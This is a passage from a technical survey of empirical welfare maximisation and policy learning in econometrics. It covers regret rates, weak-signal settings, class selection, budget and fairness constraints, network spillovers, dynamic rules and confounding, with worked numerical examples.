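The near-tie between the two ceilings also shows how much regret in a single population can differ from the worst case. If the third group's effect is exactly 4 thousand dollars, both ceilings are optimal and regret is zero. If it is 4.1, choosing the wrong ceiling costs \$33 per applicant, but the chance of choosing it falls quickly towards zero once the sample is large enough. Regret keeps falling as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$ only if the effect moves closer to 4 as the sample grows.

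Luedtke and Chambaz proved this in general. In any fixed population, the regret of EWM falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$, without a margin condition and whether or not the class contains the first best. Their proof starts from an inequality already implicit in the standard one:

$$
W(G^*) - W(\hat G) \;\le\; \big[W_n(\hat G) - W(\hat G)\big] - \big[W_n(G^*) - W(G^*)\big] .
$$

Kitagawa and Tetenov bound the two estimation errors separately. Luedtke and Chambaz bound the difference between them, in which everyone whom $\hat G$ and $G^*$ treat alike cancels out. As the sample grows, the share of people whom the two policies treat differently goes to zero, so the difference shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This holds even when several policies are best, since $G^*$ can be whichever of them is closest to $\hat G$. The result covers every class with a finite VC dimension and some larger ones. If the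 propensity score is unknown, the estimates have to be about as accurate as Athey and Wager require.

The theorem doesn't specify how much faster than $1/\sqrt n$ regret falls. The difference could be slight, depending on the policy class and on how many people have treatment effects near zero. Luedtke and Chambaz expect regret to fall no faster than $1/n$ in most problems. The exception is choosing from a short list of policies when the treatment probabilities are known, where regret can fall much faster.

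### The exchange over efficient estimation

An efficient estimate of a policy's value has the smallest standard error that any regular method can achieve in large samples. Athey and Wager argued in 2017 that analysts should learn policies from such estimates because the bound on regret is proportional to their standard error. Luedtke and Chambaz agreed that efficient estimates are valuable but questioned this argument, since regret falls faster than the standard error and so need not be proportional to it. They acknowledged that, at any sample size, some population has enough people with treatment effects near zero to keep regret at $1/\sqrt n$, and they thought it likely that the standard error governs worst-case regret.

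Luedtke and Chambaz described the 2017 theorem as applying to a fixed population, as their own does. Athey and Wager, whose theorem lets the population change with the sample size, replied in their December 2018 draft by comparing the size of treatment effects with $1/\sqrt n$. If effects shrink faster than that, nobody can learn a good policy, but a bad one loses almost no welfare. If effects are larger, a big sample makes the right policy obvious, and Luedtke and Chambaz's faster rates apply. If effects are about the same size as $1/\sqrt n$, the problem is "neither trivial nor impossible", and the precision of the estimates determines the regret.

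Suppose the agency trains everybody if the estimated net gain is positive and nobody otherwise. In the job-training study, the estimate was \$383 with a standard error of about \$329. In the table, the true gain is assumed to be \$383 at the original sample size. It then either stays fixed, as in Luedtke and Chambaz, or halves whenever the standard error halves, as in Athey and Wager.

| People | Standard error | Regret, gain fixed at \$383 | Shrinking gain | Regret, shrinking gain |
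|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,204 | \$329 | \$47 | \$383 | \$47 |
| 44,816 | \$165 | \$3.80 | \$192 | \$23 |
| 179,264 | \$82 | less than a cent | \$96 | \$12 |

Both theorems are correct, but they hold different things fixed. Luedtke and Chambaz hold the population fixed, so the decision gets easier as the sample grows, while Athey and Wager hold fixed the difficulty of the decision, measured by the gain divided by its standard error.

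An agency has only one sample, so what matters is the ratio of the likely gain to the standard error. That ratio is about 1.2 in the job-training study, which makes Athey and Wager's setting the more relevant one. Luedtke and Chambaz are right that regret isn't proportional to the standard error, but a more precise estimate lowers regret in both settings. If a better estimator cuts the standard error by 10%, regret falls from \$47 to \$38 in the first row, and from \$3.80 to \$1.90 with four times as many people and a fixed gain.

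### When effects are as small as the noise

Large technology companies run many experiments with millions of users and tiny effects. They also record enough about each user to make separate decisions for a great many groups. Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Policy Learning with Weak Signals*. They divide users into $K$ cells and assume that each cell's effect is at most a fixed multiple of its standard error. More data then bring more cells, but the estimate in each cell gets no more precise.

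Consider one cell first. Treating it if its estimate is positive is the sign rule, whose worst-case regret is 0.17 standard errors. To derive that number, let $t$ be the true effect and $\sigma$ the standard error. For a positive effect, the rule errs when noise pushes the estimate below zero, so

$$
\text{regret} = t\,\Phi\!\Big(-\frac{t}{\sigma}\Big) = \sigma\, u\,\Phi(-u), \qquad u = \frac{t}{\sigma}.
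$$

The maximum is where the slope is zero, which means $\Phi(-u) = u\,\varphi(u)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The solution is $u \approx 0.75$. The chance of a mistake is then about 0.227, so the maximum is $0.75 \times 0.227 \approx 0.17$.

No rule has a smaller worst-case loss than the sign rule. If the effect is equally likely to be $+0.75\sigma$ or $-0.75\sigma$, the best any rule can do is follow the sign of the estimate, which loses $0.17\sigma$ on average. With the job-training study's standard error of \$329, that loss is \$56 per person, which is the sign rule's worst case and occurs when the true gain or loss is about \$247. If an agency knew the effect could not exceed \$100 in either direction, its worst case would be \$38.

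If a separate coin is tossed for each cell, one cell's data give no information about another cell's coin, so the average regret per person is still 0.17 standard errors, however many cells there are. Koch and colleagues prove that this is the exact worst case when all cells may be equally noisy, and that treating the cells with positive estimates achieves it. If a hundred agencies each ran a trial the size of the job-training study, and training effects in one place were unrelated to those in another, they would have 1.1 million records between them and could still lose \$56 per person. The EWM bound does not shrink either if the sample grows in proportion to the number of cells, because $v$ equals that number and $v/n$ stays constant.

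If the agency splits the trial's 11,204 people into a hundred equal cells, the standard error in each cell rises to about \$3,290 and the worst-case regret rises to about \$559 per person.

### What to aim for when signals are weak

Koch and colleagues first show that one can estimate how much the best policy would gain without learning the policy itself, but the estimate improves very slowly as the number of cells, $K$, grows. Adding up the positive estimates overstates the gain, because noise alone makes some estimates positive. If every true effect were zero and every standard error \$329, this method would give an estimated gain of \$131 per person. Another estimator corrects this bias if the standard errors are known. Its error shrinks like $\ln(\ln K)/\ln K$, which is 0.33 for a hundred cells and 0.19 for a million. They conclude that this is too slow to be useful.

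In practice, they propose assuming that similar cells have similar effects and averaging the estimates of neighbouring cells. The agency then treats a cell if its smoothed estimate is positive. The worst-case regret is at most the average error from mixing different cells plus 0.17 times the average standard error after smoothing. Suppose each cell's estimate becomes the mean of nine equally noisy ones. The standard error falls from \$329 to \$110, and 0.17 times \$110 is about \$19. If the average error from mixing cells is \$20, the bound is \$39, compared with \$56 without smoothing.

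The best amount of smoothing depends on how quickly effects change from cell to cell. If effects change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance and cells are defined by $d$ characteristics, regret falls like $K^{-1/(2+d)}$, where $K$ is the number of cells. With two characteristics, halving regret takes sixteen times as many cells. Koch and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate, and that choosing the amount of smoothing by cross-validation can achieve the same rate.

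In a simulation with a hundred cells, treating those with positive estimates got the sign of the effect wrong in 45% of cells and captured 14% of the attainable gain. The best smoother captured 46%, but the formula that set its amount of smoothing used the true smoothness of the effects. The stronger evidence comes from two experiments at Netflix, one with about 20 million users and one with about 15 million. Koch and colleagues sorted the users into a hundred cells by predicted engagement and length of subscription. The raw estimates were very noisy even at this scale. In both experiments, a smoothed policy produced significantly higher engagement than either treating everyone or treating no one, measured on users whose data were not used to fit it. Koch and colleagues keep the outcome measure confidential, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret.

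### Margin arguments in robust policy learning

A robust policy does well in the worst of several possible populations, not only in the one that supplied the data. Sawarni and colleagues allow the distribution of outcomes to shift by up to a distance $\alpha$ and consider policies that may toss a coin for some people. Maximising worst-case welfare is then the same as maximising welfare with an abstention bonus of $\alpha/2$, where a coin toss counts as abstaining. If the shift can be as large as \$500, an unrestricted planner would toss a coin for anyone whose effect is smaller than \$500 in either direction. The possible shift makes close calls unimportant, much as a margin condition makes them rare, and the nearly $1/n$ bound carries over.

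Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, instead considers shifts in the mix of people and proves what he describes as the first fast rate for such problems under a margin condition. The obvious method estimates a policy's worst-case welfare by reweighting the sample towards the people for whom the policy does worst. Reweighting also picks up noise, and the resulting bias, of order $1/\sqrt n$, cancels any gain from the margin condition.

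Mandal's solution is to rewrite the worst case as a maximum over two auxiliary numbers and to estimate those numbers on a separate part of the data. A smooth function is flat at its maximum, so an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the numbers changes the welfare estimate only by order $1/n$, apart from a logarithm. The regret is then at most of order

$$
\Big(\frac{d\,\ln n}{n}\Big)^{\frac{1+a}{2+a}} + \frac{M}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1}{n^{\beta+\gamma}} ,
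$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in the policy class, and the errors of the outcome regression and the propensity score shrink like $n^{-\beta}$ and $n^{-\gamma}$.

The second term makes the fast rate harder to reach with observational data. If both errors shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, which is enough for the usual rate, their product shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. With $a = 1$, the exponents $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have to add up to at least 2/3. The proof works for the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a measure of distance between populations, and for the chi-squared divergence if the shifts are small. It fails for a third common measure, conditional value at risk, because the function to maximise is then not smooth. Mandal leaves open whether a fast rate is possible in that case.

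The theorem also requires the policy class to contain the first-best policy, which limits its practical value. As Kitagawa and Tetenov point out, the first-best policy does not depend on the mix of people, as long as the effect for each kind of person stays the same. An agency whose class contains that policy can therefore aim at it with ordinary EWM. Robust methods have more to offer when the class excludes the first-best policy, a case that Mandal's fast rate does not cover.

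*Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) uses a margin condition for a different purpose. The paper bounds worst-case regret using a smooth approximation, and the condition makes the approximation error shrink faster by limiting the share of people close to a tie. The outcome regression can then be less accurate, provided that the propensity score estimate converges quickly enough.

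## Choice of policy class, budgets, fairness and networks, since 2018

The EWM guarantee assumes that the agency is given its policy class, can afford every policy in it, and cares only about the average outcome, and that treatments affect only the people who receive them. Many agencies don't meet all of these conditions. Since 2018 researchers have relaxed each one, and they have usually counted a method as successful if its regret still falls like $\sqrt{v/n}$.

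### Approximation and estimation error

Kitagawa and Tetenov left open how an agency should choose the class when it is free to do so. A larger class may contain a better policy, but it also gives the search more noise to fit. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan separate the two effects. Let $\mathcal G$ be the widest class the agency would accept, $\mathcal G_1, \mathcal G_2, \dots$ a list of simpler classes inside it, and $\hat G_k$ the EWM policy from class $k$. Then

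$$
W^*_{\mathcal G} - E\big[W(\hat G_k)\big] = \underbrace{W^*_{\mathcal G} - W^*_{\mathcal G_k}}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{W^*_{\mathcal G_k} - E\big[W(\hat G_k)\big]}_{\text{estimation error}} .
$$

The approximation error is the welfare lost because class $k$ leaves out better policies, and more data cannot reduce it. The estimation error is EWM's regret within the class, which is at most of order $\sqrt{v_k/n}$, where $v_k$ is the VC dimension of class $k$.

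The best compromise depends on the sample size. In this invented example, the estimation error is $3,000 per person times $\sqrt{v/n}$.

| Class | VC dimension | Approximation error | Total error, 900 people | Total error, 14,400 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | $200 | $300 | $225 |
| Medium | 4 | $60 | $260 | $110 |
| Complex | 16 | $0 | $400 | $100 |

An agency cannot fill in such a table, because the approximation errors depend on the treatment effects it is trying to learn. Comparing the highest estimated welfare in each class does not help either, because if each class contains the previous one, the largest class always has the highest estimate, even when training has no effect on anyone.

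### Penalised welfare maximisation

Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's solution is to subtract a penalty $C_n(k)$ for overfitting from each class's estimated welfare. They choose the class with the highest value of

$$
W_n(\hat G_k) - C_n(k) - \sqrt{k/n},
$$

and use the EWM policy from that class. The ideal penalty would be $W_n(\hat G_k) - W(\hat G_k)$, the exact amount by which the estimate overstates the policy's true welfare. Nobody knows that amount, so they propose two ways to approximate it.

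The first uses the random signs from the proof of the EWM bound. It multiplies each person's score by a random sign, finds the policy in the class with the highest total, and averages that total over many draws. This measures how well the class can fit noise. However, it requires a new EWM search for every draw and class, which is too slow for most classes.

The holdout penalty is easier to compute. The analyst learns a policy from each class on three quarters of the records, then estimates the welfare of each policy again on the remaining quarter. The penalty is the drop from the first estimate to the second. Subtracting it from the first estimate leaves the second, so apart from the small term $\sqrt{k/n}$, the method picks the policy that does best on the held-out records. Suppose an earnings ceiling gains $1,000 on the first part of the data and $900 on the second, a straight-line rule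 gains $1,300 and $950, and a deep tree gains $2,000 and $600. The method picks the straight line, although the tree had the highest first estimate. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan use most of the records for learning because they found that learning the policies well matters more than testing them precisely.

If a share $\ell$ of the records is held out, the regret of the penalised rule is at most

$$
\min_k \left\{ \frac{CM}{\kappa\sqrt{1-\ell}}\sqrt{\frac{v_k}{n}} + \big(W^*_{\mathcal G}-W^*_{\mathcal G_k}\big) + \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \right\} + \frac{g\,M}{\kappa\sqrt{\ell}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n},
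$$

where $C$ is the constant from the EWM bound and $g$ grows very slowly with $M/\kappa$. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality, because it compares the method with someone who already knows which class has the best balance of the two errors. With a quarter of the records held out, the estimation term is about 15% larger than if EWM had used all of them.

If the best policy in $\mathcal G$ belongs to class $k$, the approximation error is zero and regret falls like $\sqrt{v_k/n}$, even though the analyst does not know which class to use. No procedure can guarantee a faster rate, even if the analyst knows the right class in advance, because the first-best policy belongs to the class in the populations used to prove Kitagawa and Tetenov's lower bound.

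The term $\sqrt{k/n}$ doesn't change with the units of the outcome, so the choice of units can affect which class is selected. With the 9,223 people in the smaller JTPA sample, the penalty on the fourth class is about one cent larger than the penalty on the first if earnings are recorded in dollars. If they are recorded in units of $100,000, the difference is about $1,040, enough to rule out any class but the simplest. The term is needed only when the list of classes is infinite, so an analyst with a short list can drop it.

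In Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's simulation, the gain from choosing the class was modest. People had five recorded characteristics, two of which were useful for deciding whom to treat. Compared with EWM using thresholds on all five, average regret was 6% lower for EWM using thresholds on two and 4% lower for the penalised rule, which had to select how many to use.

Penalisation is more valuable when the agency's policy class has infinite VC dimension, such as the class of scholarship rules whose minimum grade may rise with parental income in any pattern. An agency can approximate the boundary with $T$ straight segments, which gives a class with VC dimension at most $T+2$. If students are spread fairly evenly over grades and incomes, $T$ segments can match any rising boundary except for a share of students of order $1/T$. Balancing this loss against an estimation error of order $\sqrt{T/n}$ gives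 about $n^{1/3}$ segments and regret of order $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the regret takes eight times as many students. The penalised rule can find a suitable number of segments without this calculation.

### Choosing a class with observational data

When the analyst has to estimate the propensity score, the penalised rule's bound gains the same slow term as the e-hybrid rule's.

*Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* removes that term. The method corrects the bias of a machine-learned propensity score by adjusting the weights, instead of using the regression correction in the doubly robust score. It also replaces the single holdout sample with cross-validation, so the choice of class depends less on how the analyst splits the data. For a list of $L$ classes, not knowing the best one adds a term of order $\sqrt{\ln L/n}$ to the regret bound, which is only about 1.7 times as large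 for a thousand classes as for ten.

The guarantee does not cover running the search again on all the records after finding the best class, as an analyst would normally do. A class that does well on a subsample may not do well after retraining, so the method keeps a policy that it learned on part of the data.

Both oracle inequalities assume overlap. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, add coverage to approximation and complexity as a third source of error. Coverage depends on how often the data contain the treatments that a policy would choose. The paper proves that no method can guarantee the best trade-off among all three at once. Ye proves that the Bayesian comparison of linear rules with decision trees eventually picks the better class in any fixed population. An oracle inequality is a stronger guarantee, because it limits the welfare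 loss and covers all populations that meet the assumptions.

### Limited places and limited money

With places for a share $K$ of the population and Kitagawa and Tetenov's lottery among eligible people, the gain from policy $G$ is

$$
\min\left\{1,\ \frac{K}{P(X\in G)}\right\}\cdot E\big[\tau(X)\,1\{X\in G\}\big].
$$

EWM estimates both the gain and the share of eligible people from the sample. An error in the share changes the estimated welfare by at most $M$ times that error. Across a whole policy class, errors in the shares are also of order $\sqrt{v/n}$, so limiting the number of places does not slow the rate.

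The lottery can be wasteful. Suppose half of the eligible people would gain $6,000 from training, half would gain $2,000, and there are places for half of them. A lottery would gain an average of $4,000 per place, while giving priority to the first group would gain $6,000. Bhattacharya and Dupas showed in 2012 that, if the agency faces no other restrictions, the best policy treats everyone whose effect exceeds a cutoff. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) notes that the cutoff applies to gains adjusted for cost when some people are more expensive to treat. For example, if one group gains $3,000 per person at a cost of $500 and another gains $4,000 at a cost of $2,000, the agency should give priority to the second group when places are scarce and to the first when money is scarce.

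Agencies often don't know what a policy will cost, because some eligible people never enrol and those who do may need very different amounts of help. Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, studies an agency that must estimate both benefits and costs from an experiment. It seems reasonable to ask that, in large samples, the chosen policy will very probably be within budget and will very probably have at least as much benefit as any policy within budget. Sun proves that no method can have both properties uniformly, meaning at a sample size that works for all populations.

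When a policy's cost has to be estimated, no method can reliably choose the best affordable policy in every population. For example, an agency with a budget of $500 per person might be choosing between two earnings ceilings. The low ceiling gains $600 per person and is certainly affordable. The high ceiling gains $900 but costs exactly $500 in one population and $501 in another, so the agency should choose it only in the first. With 10,000 records and a standard deviation of $2,000, the estimated cost has a standard error of $20, so the data from the two populations look almost the same. Any method's chance of choosing the high ceiling differs by at most about two percentage points between them, so it cannot be near 100% in the first and near zero in the second. A larger sample could distinguish $500 from $501, but the same problem would arise with a smaller difference, such as one cent.

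The obvious method is to run EWM only on the policies whose estimated cost is within budget. In the first population, it rejects the high ceiling half the time and loses $300 per person. In the second, it chooses the high ceiling 48% of the time and overspends. Sun proves that this method has neither property in general.

Sun therefore proposes two rules, each with one of the properties. The mistake-controlling rule keeps the chance of overspending small. In the example, it might accept the high ceiling only if the ceiling's estimated cost is below about $467, which leaves a margin of 1.65 standard errors. If the true cost is $500, the agency would then reject the ceiling 95% of the time.

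The trade-off rule allows overspending but puts a price on it. The agency chooses a price $\lambda$ for each dollar above the budget $B$ and maximises the estimated value of

$$
\text{benefit}(G) - \lambda\,\max\{0,\ \text{cost}(G)-B\}.
$$

At $\lambda = 3$, the high ceiling is better unless it overspends by more than $100. The agency will choose it in both populations, and a one-dollar error in cost counts as a loss of three dollars. Small errors in the estimated cost now have small consequences, so the standard EWM argument works. The estimation error is at most the error in the benefit plus $\lambda$ times the error in the cost. If costs are bounded, the chosen policy's benefit therefore falls short of the best affordable policy's by at most a multiple of $(1+\lambda)\sqrt{v/n}$.

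Sun applied both rules to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, using data from a 2008 experiment in Oregon. The state set a single income limit relative to household size, and Sun let the limit vary with the number of children while keeping the budget at its current level. The mistake-controlling rule tightened eligibility, because costs varied so much between households that few expansions were safely within budget. The trade-off rule expanded eligibility for many households, especially those with children. That expansion depends on the dollar value the policy maker places on better health, which an experiment cannot determine.

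### Goals other than the average

A policy with a high average outcome can leave some people much worse off. In later work on equality-minded treatment choice, Kitagawa and Tetenov rank people by their outcomes under a policy and give more weight to lower ranks. The standard Gini weights fall from two for the person at the bottom to one at the median and zero at the top. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* instead maximises the average outcome of the worst-off share $\alpha$ of the population.

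| | Outcomes | Average | Gini-weighted | Worst-off half | Worst-off quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2, 10, 12, 16 | 10 | 7.25 | 6 | 2 |
| Policy B | 5, 8, 10, 13 | 9 | 7.38 | 6.5 | 5 |

EWM cannot handle such goals by adding up fixed scores. Whether someone belongs to the worst-off half depends on everybody else's outcome, and therefore on the policy. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* uses a different formula for the same quantity:

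$$
W_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac1\alpha\,E\big[\min\{Y(G)-\eta,\ 0\}\big]\right\},
$$

where $Y(G)$ is a person's outcome under the policy. The best $\eta$ is the outcome that separates the worst-off share from the rest. Policy A with $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\eta = 10$ gives $10 + 2 \times (-8/4) = 6$, as in the table. For any fixed $\eta$, this is ordinary welfare with a transformed outcome, so the analyst can use doubly robust scores and search over policies and $\eta$ together.

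The search has only one extra parameter, and regret still falls like $\sqrt{v/n}$ for a fixed $\alpha$. But outcomes above $\eta$ all count as zero, so the standard error of the estimate grows roughly like $1/\sqrt\alpha$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. An agency that focuses on the worst-off quarter therefore needs about four times as many people as one that averages over everyone to get the same relative precision.

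In the JTPA data, policies learned for the bottom 25% or 30% of earners also did fairly well by other criteria. Policies learned for the average or for the bottom 80% could cause large losses for the bottom quarter. These groups are defined by earnings after the policy takes effect, so raising the average for the lowest earners need not help the people who were poorest before it.

*Locally Robust Policy Learning* (2025) covers measures of inequality and social mobility that compare people in pairs. The Gini coefficient, for example, depends on the average difference in income between two randomly chosen people. The $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ people are not independent, because each person appears in many of them. The proof uses an idea from Hoeffding's 1963 paper, which is to group the pairs into rounds, as in a round-robin tournament, so that each person appears once per round. With four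 people, the six pairs fit into three rounds. The pairs within each round are independent, and averaging over the rounds gives a bound as if there were $n/2$ independent observations. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* reports bounds of the same $\sqrt{v/n}$ form for rank-weighted welfare, the worst-off share and these pairwise measures.

### Fairness between groups

An agency may also want to limit differences between groups, such as men and women. Sun points out that a fairness constraint has the same mathematical form as a budget. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. A court could look for a rule that follows the program as closely as possible without this disparity. The disparity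 then replaces the cost in the constraint, the budget is zero, and the court has to estimate the disparity.

Sun's impossibility result also applies to fairness constraints, where it is probably a greater obstacle than it is for budgets. If accuracy and fairness conflict, the best permitted rule has a disparity of exactly zero, and in this borderline case small estimation errors change which rule is chosen.

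A strict fairness constraint can also leave every group worse off than it could be. Suppose policy A raises women's earnings by $5,000 and men's by $1,000, policy B raises them by $4,000 and $3,000, and policy C raises both by $2,000. A rule that requires equal gains selects C, although both groups would be better off under B. In *Fair Policy Targeting* (2024), Davide Viviano and Jelena Bradic avoid this by first discarding any policy if another would make some group better off and no group worse off. They then select the fairest of the remaining policies, which in this example is B. Their regret bound limits how much less fair the learned policy can be than the fairest policy left after the first step.

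### When one person's treatment affects another

Davide Viviano's *Policy Targeting under Network Interference* (2019) extends EWM to people connected in a network, where a person's outcome may depend on their own treatment and on how many of their neighbours were treated. Vaccines, for example, also protect people who don't get them. Estimating a policy's welfare by weighting requires people whose own treatment and number of treated neighbours both match the policy. Each person's weight is one over the probability of that combination.

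These probabilities shrink quickly as people have more neighbours. If a coin toss assigned each treatment, someone with $d$ neighbours had a probability of

$$
\frac{1}{2^{d+1}}\binom{d}{b}
$$

of receiving a particular treatment while exactly $b$ neighbours were treated. With two neighbours and $b = 1$, this is 1/4. With five neighbours, all treated, it is 1/64, so one matching person stands for 64.

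The outcomes of people with a common neighbour are also no longer independent. The proof therefore sorts people into groups whose members are all more than two steps apart in the network. If nobody has more than $D$ neighbours, at most $D^2$ people are within two steps of any person, so $D^2 + 1$ groups are enough. The usual EWM argument applies within each group, and adding up the groups multiplies the bound by at most $\sqrt{D^2+1}$.

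The rate is still $1/\sqrt n$ if $D$ stays fixed as the sample grows, and Viviano notes that this matches the lower bound for people who don't affect one another. But the bound can be much larger. With $D = 5$, as in the farmers' insurance data Viviano analysed, the number of groups is 26 and the smallest probability is 1/64 instead of 1/2. Since large-sample bounds grow like one over the square root of that probability, keeping the bound unchanged could take $26 \times 32 = 832$ times as many people. The true increase should be far smaller, because most people have fewer than five neighbours and few policies would treat all of them.

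Ananth (2026), in *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations*, allows a few people to have very many connections and limits only the average number. The agency learns from a pilot population of $n$ people and then distributes a limited supply, such as bed nets against malaria, in a target population. When links are absent or spillovers vanish, the regret bound is

$$
C M s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+N\ln(12\,e\,Q^2)}{n\gamma}} .
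$$

Here $N$ is the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to choices among more than two options, and $Q$ is the number of ways to distribute the supply. $\gamma$ is the smallest relevant exposure probability, and $s$ limits how much more common any kind of person can be in the target population than in the pilot. This is the usual $1/\sqrt n$ bound, with an added logarithm because the agency chooses a whole allocation at once. For example, there are 21,700 ways to give at most five nets to 20 households, and with $N = 1$ the logarithm makes the bound about five times as large.

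Spillovers add terms to the regret bound that depend on how likely links are. If the average number of contacts stays constant as the pilot grows, these terms also shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. If any two people are linked with a fixed probability, the terms don't shrink and the bound is useless. Ananth's lower bound has the same dependence on $n$, but its proof uses populations without links, so it is unknown whether the extra terms are necessary.

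The exposure probabilities are a greater problem in practice. If all 20 households in a target village are connected to each other, the probability of a particular exposure can be as low as one in a million. The guarantee is therefore most useful for small target groups or sparse networks.

Ananth also compares joint allocations with ordinary policies, which must treat two people alike if they have the same characteristics and the same kind of neighbourhood. Suppose four identical people stand in a ring, each linked to two others. Treatment raises a person's outcome by 1 if exactly one neighbour is also treated, and otherwise lowers it by 1. Treating two adjacent people raises the total by 2. An ordinary policy must treat all four or none, so its best choice is to treat nobody.

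Some decisions change the network itself. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* studies seating plans in Hungarian classrooms, where sitting together can start a friendship. Compared with random seating, a plan learned to maximise the number of friendships was predicted to reduce weaker students' access to stronger friends. A plan learned to maximise that access was predicted to increase both access and the number of friendships. These predictions come from fitted models, and the researchers did not try the plans in a classroom.

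### Treatment in stages and over time

An agency may also treat people more than once, for example by offering a course first and help with job search later. Shosei Sakaguchi's *Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Assignment Rules under Policy Constraints* (2021) gives two versions of EWM for this case. The backward procedure first learns the policy for the last stage, then learns the policy for the previous stage assuming the learned last-stage policy will follow, and so on. The simultaneous procedure searches for the best combination of policies for all stages at once.

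The backward procedure is easier to compute because it splits one large search into several small ones, but it is reliable only if the policy classes for all stages after the first contain the first-best policy. Suppose a coin toss decided who got each service in the experiment, and average earnings in thousands of dollars were as follows.

| | No job-search help | Job-search help |
|---|---|---|
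| No course | 5 | 12 |
| Course | 15 | 12 |

The law requires the agency to give job-search help to everyone or to nobody. The backward procedure starts with the second stage, where help gives an average of 12 against 10 without it, so it chooses help for everyone. The course then makes no difference, and the procedure ends at 12. The simultaneous procedure compares all four combinations and chooses the course without help, which gives 15. If the law let the agency base job-search help on whether someone took the course, the backward procedure would also reach 15, because it would withhold help from people who took the course and then choose the course.

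Sakaguchi proves that regret falls at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ for both procedures when their conditions hold. The bound grows with the number of stages, because fewer people in the data will have followed any particular plan. If a coin toss decides treatment at each stage, about a quarter of people follow a given plan over two stages, and about one in a thousand over ten.

A central bank or health ministry has a single history to learn from instead of a sample of people. Kitagawa, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Policy Choice in Time Series by Empirical Welfare Maximization*, treat past periods as the observations and choose the rule that would have done best on average. This requires that past decisions were as good as random given the recorded history, and that past periods are informative about the next one. The second assumption is harder to defend here than for a sample of people, because the economy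 changes. The planner also has to decide whether to maximise welfare given the history so far or on average over all possible histories. The first goal usually suits a government facing a particular crisis, but it may leave only a few past periods to learn from, those that resemble the present. Kitagawa and colleagues give conditions under which a rule's average regret also limits its regret given the actual history, so that both goals are equally easy to learn. They derive regret bounds that hold at any sample size and apply the method to restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic.

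## Unmeasured confounding and changed populations, since 2018

The guarantees so far assume that the data record everything that guided treatment decisions, and that the people in the data resemble those to whom the policy will apply. An agency that works from case files may doubt both assumptions, and more records of the same kind would not make either one true. Since 2018, researchers have therefore worked out the range of welfare that is possible when one of these assumptions fails, and how to choose a policy given that range.

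### Converging on the wrong policy

Suppose a training programme has no effect on earnings. Half of all applicants are motivated and earn 20 thousand dollars, and the other half earn 10 thousand. Caseworkers notice motivation but don't record it, and they train 80% of the motivated applicants and 20% of the others. The trained applicants then earn 18 thousand on average and the untrained ones 12 thousand. Half of all applicants got training, so the recorded propensity score is 1/2, and EWM estimates that training raises earnings by 6 thousand dollars per person.

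In general, with unlimited data the IPW estimate approaches

$$
\tilde W(G) = E\big[\,E[Y \mid D=1, X]\,1\{X\in G\} + E[Y \mid D=0, X]\,1\{X\notin G\}\,\big],
$$

which can differ from $W(G)$ when unconfoundedness fails. The proof of the EWM bound still works with $\tilde W$ in place of $W$, so the chosen policy approaches the maximum of the wrong quantity at the usual rate, $\sqrt{v/n}$. If training costs 2 thousand dollars, the true regret in the example tends to 2 thousand dollars per person as records accumulate. The standard errors give no warning, and neither does a test on held-out records, which contain the same bias. Doubly robust scores have the same limit.

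*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives hormone replacement therapy as a real case of unmeasured confounding. An observational study found 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women who took it. Researchers running a parallel clinical trial had to stop the therapy arm early because heart disease was dangerously common in it.

### Choosing from a range

Suppose an agency knows nothing about how people came to be treated, and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. In one group, a tenth of the people got the treatment and averaged 0.7, and the rest averaged 0.5. If everyone in the group got the treatment, the average would be between $0.1\times0.7 + 0.9\times0 = 0.07$ and $0.07 + 0.9 = 0.97$. If nobody did, it would be between 0.45 and 0.55. The average effect is therefore between $0.07-0.55=-0.48$ and $0.97-0.45=0.52$.

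EWM treats everyone, because 0.7 exceeds 0.5. A planner who maximises worst-case welfare treats nobody, because the guaranteed average is 0.07 with treatment and 0.45 without. A planner who minimises worst-case regret treats everyone, because the largest possible loss is 0.48 from treating everyone and 0.52 from treating nobody.

Randomising lowers the worst-case regret. If the planner treats a share $\delta$ of the group, the loss is $0.52(1-\delta)$ when the effect is 0.52 and $0.48\,\delta$ when it is $-0.48$. These losses are equal at $\delta = 0.52$, where each is about 0.25. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general formula from Manski's 2009 work, in which the treated share is the largest loss from not treating divided by the sum of that loss and the largest loss from treating.

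With a range of possible effects this wide, the decision depends on the planner's criterion and the assumed maximum outcome. A planner who maximises worst-case welfare tends to favour whichever option there is more data on. Even if every treated person had scored 1, the guaranteed welfare would be 0.10 for treatment and 0.45 for no treatment. A planner who minimises regret also considers missed gains, which depend on the assumed range of outcomes. If outcomes could reach 2 instead of 1, the largest possible loss would be 0.58 from treating everybody and 1.42 from treating nobody, and the treated share would rise from 52% to 71%. If the maximum were 0.9, this planner would prefer treating nobody to treating everybody.

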